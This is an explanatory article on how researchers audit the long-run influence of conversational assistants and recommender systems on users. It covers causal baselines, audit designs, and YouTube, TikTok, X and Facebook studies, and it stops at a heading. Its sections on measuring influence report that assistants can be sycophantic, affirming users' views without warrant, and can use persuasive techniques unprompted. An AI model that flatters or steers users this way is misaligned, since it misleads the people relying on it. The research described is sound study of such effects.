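# Auditing the Long-Run Influence of Conversational Assistants on Individual Users

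## What it means to audit influence on a user

An assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that uses a language model to generate replies. Around a quarter of surveyed adults in the United States and over half of those in the United Kingdom report using AI daily, according to figures in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized language models affect people over repeated sessions. People ask assistants about their work, their health, the news and their quarrels, and some have done so for years. Researchers and regulators want to know whether this changes what people believe or makes them dependent. Studies define dependence differently, but it usually means relying on the assistant in a way that is hard to give up or that displaces one's own judgment, skills or human contacts. One way to find out is an audit, which is a systematic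 test of a deployed system by people who did not build it or who report independently on it.

Suppose a user consults an assistant every day for a year. In January she rates her support for a nuclear power station near her town at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and in December she rates it at 4. She asked the assistant about reactor safety several times that year, but she also read newspapers, talked to neighbors and had a child. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone how much of the fall the assistant caused, and her own account would not settle it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study by researchers from Google and the firm Gemic, covered 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The participants consistently linked sustained use to gains in agency, but the researchers warned that greater perceived agency may not bring any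 lasting capacity.

### Two histories, one of them unseen

The usual definition of a causal effect comes from statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out a model that he credited to Donald Rubin, in which the effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between two outcomes: the one she would show after the treatment, and the one she would show after some alternative. For an assistant, let Y_t(use) be her score at time t if she has used the assistant until then, and let Y_t(comparison) be her score on the same date if she has spent the same period under the alternative. The influence on a group of users is the average of the difference between the two:

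effect at time t = average of [Y_t(use) − Y_t(comparison)]

Belief drift here means a lasting change in a person's beliefs over many conversations, compared with what the person would otherwise have believed. If an accident at a foreign reactor would have brought the user down to 5 without any assistant, the assistant's influence on her is 4 − 5, or −1, although her view moved by three points. An assistant can also influence a user whose view stays the same. If a second user stays at 7 all year but would have risen to 9 without the assistant, its influence is 7 − 9, or −2.

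Only one of the two histories happens. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and illustrated it with a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program. No test at the end of the year can show how the same child would have scored after the standard program. The problem hardly matters with a light switch, because a person can try it off and then on. That method works only if the response stays the same over time and the first trial doesn't affect the second. A year of conversation meets neither condition, because the world changes in the meantime and the user cannot unlearn what she has read.

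Researchers can't observe how the same user would have turned out without the assistant, so they estimate an average effect across users instead. If they randomly assign who uses the assistant, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and the average outcome among non-users estimates what would have happened to the users without it. But the average effect may not describe any individual user. If an assistant raised half its users' scores by two points and lowered the other half's by two, the average effect would be zero. Holland wrote of such cases that, for a particular person, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

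When people choose whether to use an assistant, users and non-users may differ from the outset. Holland showed that if a treatment shifts everyone by the same amount, the observed gap between the treated and the untreated is that amount plus whatever gap would have existed anyway. Suppose heavy users of an assistant average 6 on a loneliness scale and non-users average 4, but the heavy users would have averaged 5.5 without it. The observed gap is 2 points, of which the assistant caused 0.5. A recent bereavement, for example, may account for the other 1.5 points by making people lonelier and also giving them a reason to talk to an assistant. A confounder is a factor like this that affects both how a person uses a system and the outcome, and so creates a misleading association. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a similar case, in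 which a user grows more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the isolation may be driving the use, or both.

Studies usually report such gaps as an effect size, d, which is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). With a standard deviation of 2, the observed gap in the loneliness example gives d = 1.0, and the part the assistant caused gives d = 0.25. The term "effect size" can mislead, because researchers compute d the same way whether or not the difference is a causal effect.

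### The comparison changes the question

Holland argued that a cause has an effect only relative to another cause, so the question "Did the assistant change her mind?" is incomplete until someone names the alternative. A comparison with a year of no AI includes everything that came with the assistant, even the time it took from other activities. A comparison with a year of using a search engine excludes the effect of looking things up and isolates what conversation adds. A comparison with another company's model helps in choosing a product. Comparing the same model with and without memory isolates one design decision, which an engineer could reverse. All four answers could differ for the same user, and a regulator considering a rule about memory would learn little from the first.

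Studies differ in what they mean by a "no AI" comparison group. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), the comparison group also gave up assistants, but for one day instead of 14. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI help with fact-checking, has two groups without AI, one that read unrelated news and one that checked claims by searching alone. The researchers included both because they held that any request to evaluate a claim prompts some reflection, so no true "no-intervention" condition exists. Other studies also vary the assistant's manner. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested flattering, challenging and neutral versions alongside a group with no AI. A measurement taken before use began cannot replace a comparison group, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*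 (2026) treats this substitution as a common confusion over the word "baseline".

The effect of the choice of baseline is clearest in work on recommenders, systems that choose or rank the items, such as videos or posts, that a user sees. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes change with what they see, and scored recommenders by how much users valued the items they chose. Judged by users' tastes at the moment of choosing, a recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement scored higher than a short-sighted one, 7.49 against 5.71. Judged by the tastes the same users started with, it scored lower, −0.08 against 1.99. It also scored lower, −1.09 against 2.01, when judged by the tastes users would have developed if shown items at random, a baseline that Carroll and colleagues proposed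 as an approximation to having no recommender. The simulated users follow an assumed rule of preference change, so the figures don't measure the size of any real effect, but they show that the same system can score better or worse than another depending on the baseline. For assistants, even the random baseline is unavailable, because random text would not be advice.

### Outputs, exposure and change

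An audit of influence may measure outputs, exposure or change. Outputs are what the system produces in response to a given input. Exposure is what a particular user receives, in what order and how often. Change is how the user's beliefs, habits or abilities differ from what they would otherwise have been. An audit measures influence, as defined above, only if it measures change against a comparison.

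Most audits of assistants measure outputs. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), for example, counted how often models use persuasive techniques unprompted in everyday conversations, across different topics and styles of user response. A high count shows that models use these techniques. It doesn't show whether the former supporter of the nuclear power station encountered any, which depends on what she asked, or whether they influenced her, which also depends on how she interpreted them.

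Exposure involves a sequence of exchanges, which a sample of single replies cannot capture. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with a user who does so once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text is similar, but the first user may only be exploring a subject, while the second may be showing a pattern that calls for concern. Similarly, forty reassuring replies from an assistant about a quarrel over one winter might deserve attention even if each is unremarkable by itself. Li and colleagues conclude that a lack of unacceptable replies in a sample cannot establish that a system is safe for sustained use. Finding a slanted reply also cannot establish that it influenced the user, who may have read it and ignored it.

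An assistant can change a user without harming them. People ask for advice because they want to think or act differently afterwards, and an assistant that corrects a user's false belief about radiation has influenced that user for the better. Li and colleagues ask researchers to specify which outcome would count as adverse, and why, before calling a change harmful.

### How auditors collect evidence

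Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In later audits, researchers sent employers résumés that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) applied the method to internet platforms and distinguished five audit designs.

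| Design | What the auditor does | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the system's source code | Companies keep the code secret, and its behavior depends on the data it receives |
| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users or collects their records with consent | Faulty memory, unrepresentative samples, no random assignment |
| Scraping audit | Sends automated requests and stores the results | The requests need not resemble a user's; terms of service often forbid them |
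| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users | Deception, false data in the system, legal risk |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | Cost |

Sandvig and colleagues considered the crowdsourced design the most promising. They had little faith in reading code, since expert programmers still disagreed in public about what Reddit's ranking algorithm did after the website had published part of it. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, later added other methods to the list, including the study of company documents. They also gave more prominence to data donation, in which users obtain their own records from a company and give them to researchers.

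These designs all work better for their original purpose than for studying influence. When a landlord or an algorithm treats two equal applicants differently, that treatment is itself the wrong the auditor set out to find. An auditor studying influence must look beyond the assistant's output and establish what reached the user and what effect it had.

Studies of assistants often use one of three designs: sock puppets, conversation logs or panels. A sock puppet is an account run by a program that imitates a user to record how a system treats it. In audits of assistants, it is usually a simulated user, which is a language model prompted to write the user's side of a conversation. Sock puppets let researchers measure outputs under close control, but they have no beliefs that could change. A conversation log is the stored record of what a user and an assistant wrote to each other, with times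 and model versions. Of the three designs, it comes closest to measuring exposure. A panel measures the same people repeatedly, so it can detect change, but researchers need a comparison group before they can attribute that change to the assistant.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) show how precise the sock puppet design can be with a recommender. Each of their programs watched 40 videos on one topic, which filled part of the YouTube homepage with that topic, and then tried one method of removing those recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of them on average. The same experiment would be much harder to run on an assistant.

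### Why an assistant is harder to audit than a recommender

Liu and colleagues could count unwanted videos because other researchers had already sorted YouTube channels by topic. A recommender draws on a catalogue of existing items, so an auditor can label the items once and then count which ones appear. An assistant writes new replies, so a person or another model has to read and score each one by a standard that others may dispute. The same question can also produce different replies, so an auditor must ask it many times to learn what is typical.

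An assistant's reply depends on both the user's words and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company gives the model before the conversation starts. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the apps for its assistant Claude begin every conversation with one, which provides up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic revises this prompt periodically, and the revisions do not apply to the API, the programming connection through which researchers usually test a model. Someone who uses the same assistant from January to December may therefore get replies produced under several different sets of instructions. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' shopping advice, notes that replies typically also involve web search and components that companies do not fully document, and that ChatGPT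 does not tell logged-out users which model has answered.

Memory is information from earlier conversations that an assistant stores and uses in later ones. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two kinds in ChatGPT: details that a user has asked it to keep, and information it draws from past chats, so a lunch suggestion may reflect a user's earlier mention of liking Thai food. Users can turn off either kind. The second dates from April 2025, when OpenAI introduced a background process that curates memories automatically. Li and colleagues distinguish memory from adapting to what the user wrote earlier in the same conversation, and from retraining, which alters the model itself. Memory matters to an auditor because a new test account and a year-old account can receive different answers to the same question. Work cited in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer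 to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found such differences between bare calls to a model and real users' personalized sessions.

The user's own words shape the reply most directly. One way they do so is through sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions when this is not warranted. Companies train models partly on which replies people prefer, and Li and colleagues cite research finding that such training can favor answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. To identify sycophancy, an auditor must judge what reply was warranted, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for a family quarrel.

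Sycophancy also makes it harder to tell what caused a change in opinion. Suppose a newspaper series in March made the user doubt the power station. Her questions to the assistant grew more skeptical, so its replies did too, and by December her support had fallen to 4. Her log would contain months of skeptical replies followed by a skeptical opinion, just as it would if the assistant had talked her out of her support. The newspaper series is a confounder, and it may not appear in the log.

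## Whether recommenders lead people to extreme content

The same difficulty arose earlier with recommenders, which may steer people toward increasingly extreme videos or merely supply what they look for. Most of the research concerns YouTube. Researchers have run hundreds of thousands of sock puppets and examined the browsing records of hundreds of thousands of people, and have reached opposite conclusions.

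### The case that recommendations pull people in

In a 2018 New York Times article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made famous the charge that YouTube promoted increasingly extreme videos because they kept people watching. She argued that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". The proposed mechanism is a loop. A viewer picks a video that suits her views, the recommender offers more like it, she watches some of them, and the next recommendations lean further in that direction. YouTube typically plays the top recommendation when a video ends, so the loop can continue for a while without her choosing anything.

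In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues looked for such journeys among people who comment on videos. They collected 72 million comments from 349 channels and sorted the political channels into three communities. "Intellectual Dark Web" channels discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. "Alt-lite" channels flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny embracing them, and "Alt-right" channels promote ideas such as a white ethnostate. Two of the researchers labeled most of the channels by hand, agreeing on 76% before discussing the rest. The team treated commenting on Alt-right videos as a sign of radicalization.

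The researchers then followed people who had commented only in the two milder communities. Of the 2017 commenters they could still track in 2018, about 12% had gone on to comment on an Alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on large media channels. They also traced roughly 40% of 2018's Alt-right commenters back to the milder communities and at most 6% to the media channels.

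These figures record change in real people over several years, which few audits of recommenders do, but they don't show what the same people would have done without recommendations. Commenters on media channels are a weak substitute for that comparison, because they probably had less interest in this kind of politics to begin with. Alt-right channels also posted few of their videos before 2016, so some viewers would have reached them late whatever YouTube recommended. When the researchers tested the recommender itself, without logging in, it rarely led to Alt-right channels. A simulated visitor who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, this happened about once in 2,000 attempts. The researchers concluded that radicalization was taking place on YouTube but that their work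 gave little insight into why.

Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, argued that visitors with no viewing history would miss the loop, and they trained 100,000 sock puppets to set it off. They first needed a measure of each video's politics. They took the Twitter users who had posted a video and counted how many well-known liberal accounts (L) and conservative accounts (C) those users followed:

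slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

The result ranges from −1, for a video that only followers of liberal accounts post, to +1, for one that only followers of conservative accounts post. The researchers divided this range into five equal bands, from left to right, and assigned each puppet to one.

In the training phase, a puppet opened YouTube in its own browser and watched 100 random videos from its band for 30 seconds each. It had no Google account, so YouTube could recognize it only through cookies. In the testing phase, the puppet recorded the recommendations on its homepage. It then opened a starting video from a fixed list with equal numbers of videos from all five bands and followed the top "up next" recommendation, up to 20 times in a row.

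The homepages matched the puppets' training, with a median slant of −0.25 for left puppets, −0.04 for center puppets and +0.29 for right puppets. The trails also moved away from the center. For right puppets, the share of videos from the right band rose from a fifth at the start to about 27% after 20 steps, or 1.37 times the starting share. For left puppets, the share of left videos rose to 1.32 times its starting level. These videos also became more one-sided, as the average slant of right videos shown to right puppets rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and that of left videos shown to left puppets moved from −0.80 to −0.86.

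This evidence establishes that YouTube's recommendations respond to a viewer's political history. Haroon and colleagues hold that it also shows radicalization, which is more doubtful. A shift of 0.05 is small on a scale two points wide, and the scale measures who shares a video rather than what is in it. A campaign speech and a white nationalist's broadcast would both score +1 if only conservatives shared them.

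### The case that viewers seek it out

Munger and Phillips proposed that supply and demand explain why extreme videos thrive on YouTube. As Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) summarize the argument in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, some people want these videos, and YouTube makes it easy for creators to reach a niche audience and earn money from it. On this view, most of the demand would remain even with a better recommender.

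An early audit by Ledwich and Zaitsev, which used accounts with no viewing history, supported this side. It found that YouTube favored mainstream media over fringe channels, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), a study of how creators and viewers contribute to extremism. But Haroon and colleagues cite the same audit as showing that 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels, 11% toward the left and 5% toward the right. Both accounts can be true, because a recommender can favor the mainstream overall while a sizable minority of its paths lead away from it.

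*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the browsing records of real people instead of test accounts. The records came from the research firm Nielsen's desktop panel, which represents the US population, and covered the 309,813 panelists who visited YouTube between January 2016 and December 2019. The researchers labeled 974 political channels from far left to far right and gave every video its channel's label. The records included other websites, so the researchers could also see which page a person had visited just before each video.

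They reasoned that if recommendations were driving people to extreme videos, viewers should watch more of this material on YouTube than elsewhere, reach it mostly from other videos, and watch more of it late in long sessions. The records fitted none of these predictions well. People who mainly watched far-right news on YouTube were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right sites elsewhere. Another YouTube video came immediately before 36% of far-right views, while an outside page came before 41%. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were no more common near the end.

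These records measure what real people watched when making their own choices, but not which recommendations they saw and ignored. The recommender may also account for more far-right views than the 36% suggests. The YouTube homepage, which also shows recommendations, preceded another 8% of far-right views, and the true figure could be higher still because people switch between browser tabs. Far-right videos grew from 0.17% to 0.30% of all viewing time over the four years while their audience shrank slightly. The average member of that audience therefore watched more, which either side could cite as support for its view.

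Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, filled the largest gap by recording recommendations as well as views. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension save a copy of each YouTube page they watched, for a median of 133 days. The researchers used experts' lists to identify 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized, and 290 "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists. Only 15% of participants watched any alternative video and 6% any extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

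Most of the participants had answered questions about race and gender in 2018. The more hostility toward women they had expressed then, the more alternative videos they watched in 2020. The researchers' model predicted 0.4 minutes a week for people at the bottom of the hostility scale and 383 minutes for those at the top. Viewing in 2020 cannot have caused attitudes that people reported two years earlier, although viewing before 2018 might have.

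Critics of YouTube often speak of "rabbit holes" without defining them. Chen and colleagues proposed four conditions and applied them in sequence, so each row below also includes the conditions above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video's channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
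| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The figures in the last row look negligible as a share of visits but less so as a share of people, since 3% of YouTube's American audience would be several million. The conditions are also strict, because they exclude subscribers, who may have discovered the channel through a recommendation years earlier. Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound and note that susceptible people may have been radicalized before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender.

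### Replaying a real person's history

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined browsing records, which show only what people chose, with a sock puppet audit, which shows only where the recommender leads. They drew the 120-video viewing histories of 125 "focal" users from a later Nielsen panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right news, who are rare in the population.

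For each focal user, four logged-in sock puppets, or bots, watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. Then they separated. One continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The second always took the top recommendation beside the current video, the third picked at random from the top 30 in that sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers scored every video by its channel's political leaning and took the difference:

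preference = score of the real person's videos − score of the videos that a recommendation-following bot watched

A positive difference means that the person went further than the recommender would have taken her. The difference was positive for all three recommendation rules. It was small for focal users who watched centrist news (effect size below 0.2) and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. For the bot that took the top recommendation, each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the difference. Thirty would add about 0.09, more than one standard deviation of the scores (0.08). Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

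Another experiment tested how long past viewing affects recommendations. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist user's history. Within about 30 more videos, their sidebars looked like a centrist's, but their homepages kept showing a few far-right videos until the experiment ended, 90 videos after the switch. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage's adjustment but made no difference to the sidebar. Liu and colleagues also found that watching one topic changed the homepage much more than the sidebar, though the topic never filled more than half of the homepage.

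Because all four bots share a history, earlier tastes cannot explain why they diverge. The design isolates the difference between following the recommender and doing what the user did next. It does not show what she would have watched without a recommender, because YouTube was showing her recommendations when she made her real choices. Suppose she always clicks the most extreme of 20 suggestions, while the top suggestion is moderate. The method would attribute the difference to her preference, although she might never have found those videos without the list. Years of earlier recommendations may also have shaped her tastes at the start.

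The design also cannot detect an effect that works through creators. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* attributes extremism partly to what platforms give people an incentive to produce. If recommendations reward extreme creators, they may increase the supply of extreme videos for everyone, including the person whose history the bots replay. Testing whether the videos changed anyone's mind requires experiments on people.

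The study also has practical limits. The researchers compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, used only desktop histories, and ran the bots in early 2023 on histories from 2021 and 2022. The estimate for the group that matters most to the dispute, those with the heaviest far-right viewing, rests on only 17 people's histories.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from how the test accounts choose videos. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West asked why an algorithm that favors extreme content does not drive people to watch it, a puzzle they called the "amplification paradox". They built a simulation with 600 users, ranging from left to right, and 600 videos on five political topics. Each video has a fixed value, or utility, for each user, and the most extreme videos have a high utility for only a few users. The recommender uses collaborative filtering,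 so it finds the ten users with the most similar histories and suggests what they watched.

To say whether the recommender amplifies a topic, the researchers needed a baseline. They used the share of the topic that a user would watch if she chose from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility:

baseline share = utility of the topic's videos to the user / utility of all videos to the user

If a topic's baseline share is 25% but it makes up half of what a user watches, the recommender has amplified it. The researchers first had simulated users pick recommendations at random, much as an audit does. For users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. When users instead picked according to utility, extreme videos never exceeded their baseline share. The same algorithm therefore appeared to radicalize users in the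 first test and moderate them in the second. The result didn't depend on the content being extreme, and the researchers expect the same pattern for any niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues present the simulation as an existence proof that one simple model with one set of parameters can reproduce both findings. It explains why random or obedient puppets exaggerate what ordinary viewers encounter. It cannot address Tufekci's claim, because the simulated users' tastes never change, unlike those in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

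Recommendations also depend on whether the user is logged in. In preliminary tests for the bot experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that viewing history affected recommendations differently for logged-out visitors than for account holders. The 2019 audit by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recorded recommendations for visitors on whom YouTube had no data, and the puppets of Haroon and colleagues had cookies but no accounts. Most of the disputed evidence on outputs therefore comes from conditions that regular users with accounts don't experience.

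The date of a study explains less of its result than is often assumed. YouTube announced in 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline" content, and later claimed that watch time from such recommendations had fallen by 50%. Outsiders cannot check this because nobody can rebuild the old system. But if the change explained why studies disagree, studies of the earlier period should show people moving toward extreme content, and later ones should not. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no such movement within sessions in browsing records that begin in 2016, while Haroon and colleagues still reported a drift in recommendations in 2022.

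An average over all viewers can also hide effects on the people who prompted the concern. If recommendations drew one viewer in a thousand to extreme content, a study of typical sessions would hardly detect it, and the browsing study acknowledges that its results reveal little about individuals or small groups. Chen and colleagues recruited extra participants who had expressed resentment about race or gender, but only 97 of them installed the browser extension. The studies therefore provide much stronger evidence against mass radicalization than against harm to a few people.

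Researchers classify extreme content differently. The commenter study places Joe Rogan's podcast in the mildest of its three communities, so the podcast's audience is part of the starting population. Chen and colleagues class it as an alternative channel, so a recommendation to it could count as a step into a rabbit hole. It accounts for 22% of the time their participants spent on alternative channels. The commenter study lists Stefan Molyneux's channel as Alt-lite, while Chen and colleagues list it as extremist. Labeling whole channels adds more error. Haroon and colleagues scored individual videos and found pro-Trump clips from CNN that earlier audits had counted as left-wing, along with everything else on the channel.

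### Accounts that a language model operates

Newer audits try to make sock puppets behave more like people. A language model, rather than a fixed rule, decides how the account responds to each post, in keeping with an assigned character. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 such accounts on X in the weeks after the November 2024 US election. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey-based typology of American political views. OpenAI's GPT-4o played each persona and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

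Every account browsed two feeds. X's algorithm selects and ranks the posts in the "For You" feed, while the "Following" feed lists posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The table gives each kind of post's share of the Following feed, then the percentage by which that share was higher or lower in the For You feed.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
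|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The algorithm showed more right-leaning posts to both left- and right-leaning accounts, which would not be expected if it simply showed people what they like. The only change in left-leaning posts that is clearly different from zero is the drop among right-leaning accounts. The changes are relative, so the 39% rise in toxic posts takes them from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%.

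The Following feed is a useful comparison because users can actually choose it. The platform still influences it, though, because the accounts in the study followed people picked from X's suggestions. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the figures capture everything that changes when a user switches feeds, not just the ranking.

The researchers also gave accounts with the same persona different ages, names or locations, to see whether X responded to these signals when behavior stayed the same. They found no average effect that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. For particular personas, 26 of 252 estimates passed the usual 5% threshold, about twice as many as expected by chance, and some were positive and others negative. Morosini and colleagues treat this part as exploratory.

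Fixing the persona in advance avoids a problem with human participants, whose political leaning researchers often infer from clicks that the feed has already influenced. But a persona that never changes cannot be radicalized, so the method leaves out the feed's effect on the person.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to steer 68 TikTok accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account searched for its assigned topic and watched 25 videos that matched its interest and point of view. It then browsed the main feed for about an hour a day, watching, liking and bookmarking videos that GPT-4.1 classified as matching and skipping the rest.

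The number of videos that accounts received on their assigned topic varied widely by topic. Over 15 days, the eight accounts interested in US politics received 5,117 political videos, which made up 60 to 80% of their feeds for most of that time. Eight accounts interested in the flat-earth theory received 735 videos about it. The groups interested in vaccines and climate change received 126 and 6 videos on those topics, respectively. Cooking videos, which the researchers had included as a neutral interest, took over those feeds, probably partly because the accounts liked every cooking video they came across. But the accounts interested in politics followed the same instructions and their feeds stayed political, so TikTok evidently does not treat all contentious subjects alike.

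Accounts that favored one political side mostly received videos from that side, but their feeds did not become more one-sided over time. Four accounts that showed equal interest in both sides received mainly left-leaning videos, whereas earlier audits, from around the 2024 election, had found that TikTok favored right-leaning videos. Pecher and colleagues suggest that the news at the time may explain their result. Four accounts over ten days are not enough to tell whether the algorithm consistently favors one side or that side's videos were popular that month.

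Even a realistic account may not give the recommender the signal that a real user would, so an audit can miss personalization. In the pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026), scripted accounts passively watched many partisan videos, and TikTok's recommendations showed no meaningful political personalization. When the accounts searched for partisan channels by name before watching them, 17 of 20 developed a feed with the intended leaning. These left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw nearly the same comments under 65 election videos, but the order differed markedly on some videos.

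## Whether changing a feed changes what people think

A test account can show that TikTok orders comments differently for two viewers, but not whether either order would change a viewer's mind. To find out, researchers have to randomly vary what real people see and then ask them what they think. Most such experiments have changed people's feeds a great deal but hardly affected their political attitudes, though the main exceptions are experiments on X.

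These experiments most often measure affective polarization, which is how much people like their own party and dislike the other. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which participants rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### The 2020 election studies

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments inside its own apps, Facebook and Instagram. The academics took no money from Meta, the lead academics had the final say over the text of the papers, and Meta could not block publication.

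In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced participants' usual algorithmic feed with one that listed the newest posts first. The Facebook part of the experiment had about 23,000 participants and ran from September 24 to December 23. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. After three months, they did not differ significantly from the comparison group in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

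The chronological feed changed so many things at once that their effects may have cancelled out. For example, the untrustworthy posts could have increased polarization while the milder language reduced it. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested a more specific change over the same three months. They estimated the political leaning of 23,377 Facebook users and of the friends, pages and groups whose posts they saw. For a random half of the users, they moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed. On a typical day, these sources supplied 143 of the 267 posts seen by a person in the comparison group, but only 92 of 255 in the treated group. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the gap than sources from the other side.

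Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They also estimated 272 effects for subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little digital literacy, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Other experiments in the series gave similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing political ads for the six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on their political knowledge or polarization. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts by sources that repeatedly published misinformation and also found no effect on attitudes.

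Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, examined that last experiment in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The experiment covered nearly 16,000 users and cut the treated group's exposure to the targeted sources by about 70%, but for a typical Facebook user this meant losing about three of the 250 posts viewed each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice, so both groups kept seeing falsehoods that the fact-checkers had missed. Nearly 80% of the content from these sources went to 23% of Facebook users. The heaviest consumers showed no effect either, though the estimates for them are less precise.

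### A comparison feed that changed midway

Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures, which it called "break-glass" changes, to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that these measures altered the ordinary feed, which Guess and colleagues had compared with the chronological one. Guess and colleagues did not report the measures in their paper. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of Facebook news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after November 3.

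Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, the gap without them would have been only about 22%:

1 − (1 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.22

The measures covered just over half of the experiment, so a fairer estimate would lie between 22% and 41%. Even that range is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues anticipated part of the objection when they acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But readers could not learn from this caveat that the ranking system changed during the experiment.

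The criticism weakens the finding about exposure more than the one about attitudes. People with the chronological feed saw considerably more untrustworthy content than the comparison group, and their attitudes still did not measurably differ. However, the public does not know the exact effects or timing of most of the 63 measures. If those measures also suppressed posts that normally polarize people, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithm. Its null result would then be weak evidence about the algorithm people use in an ordinary year.

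The like-minded-sources experiment is less vulnerable, because both groups used the algorithmic feed under the same emergency measures. The comparison remained fair, but it took place on a calmer platform than usual.

### Experiments on YouTube and X

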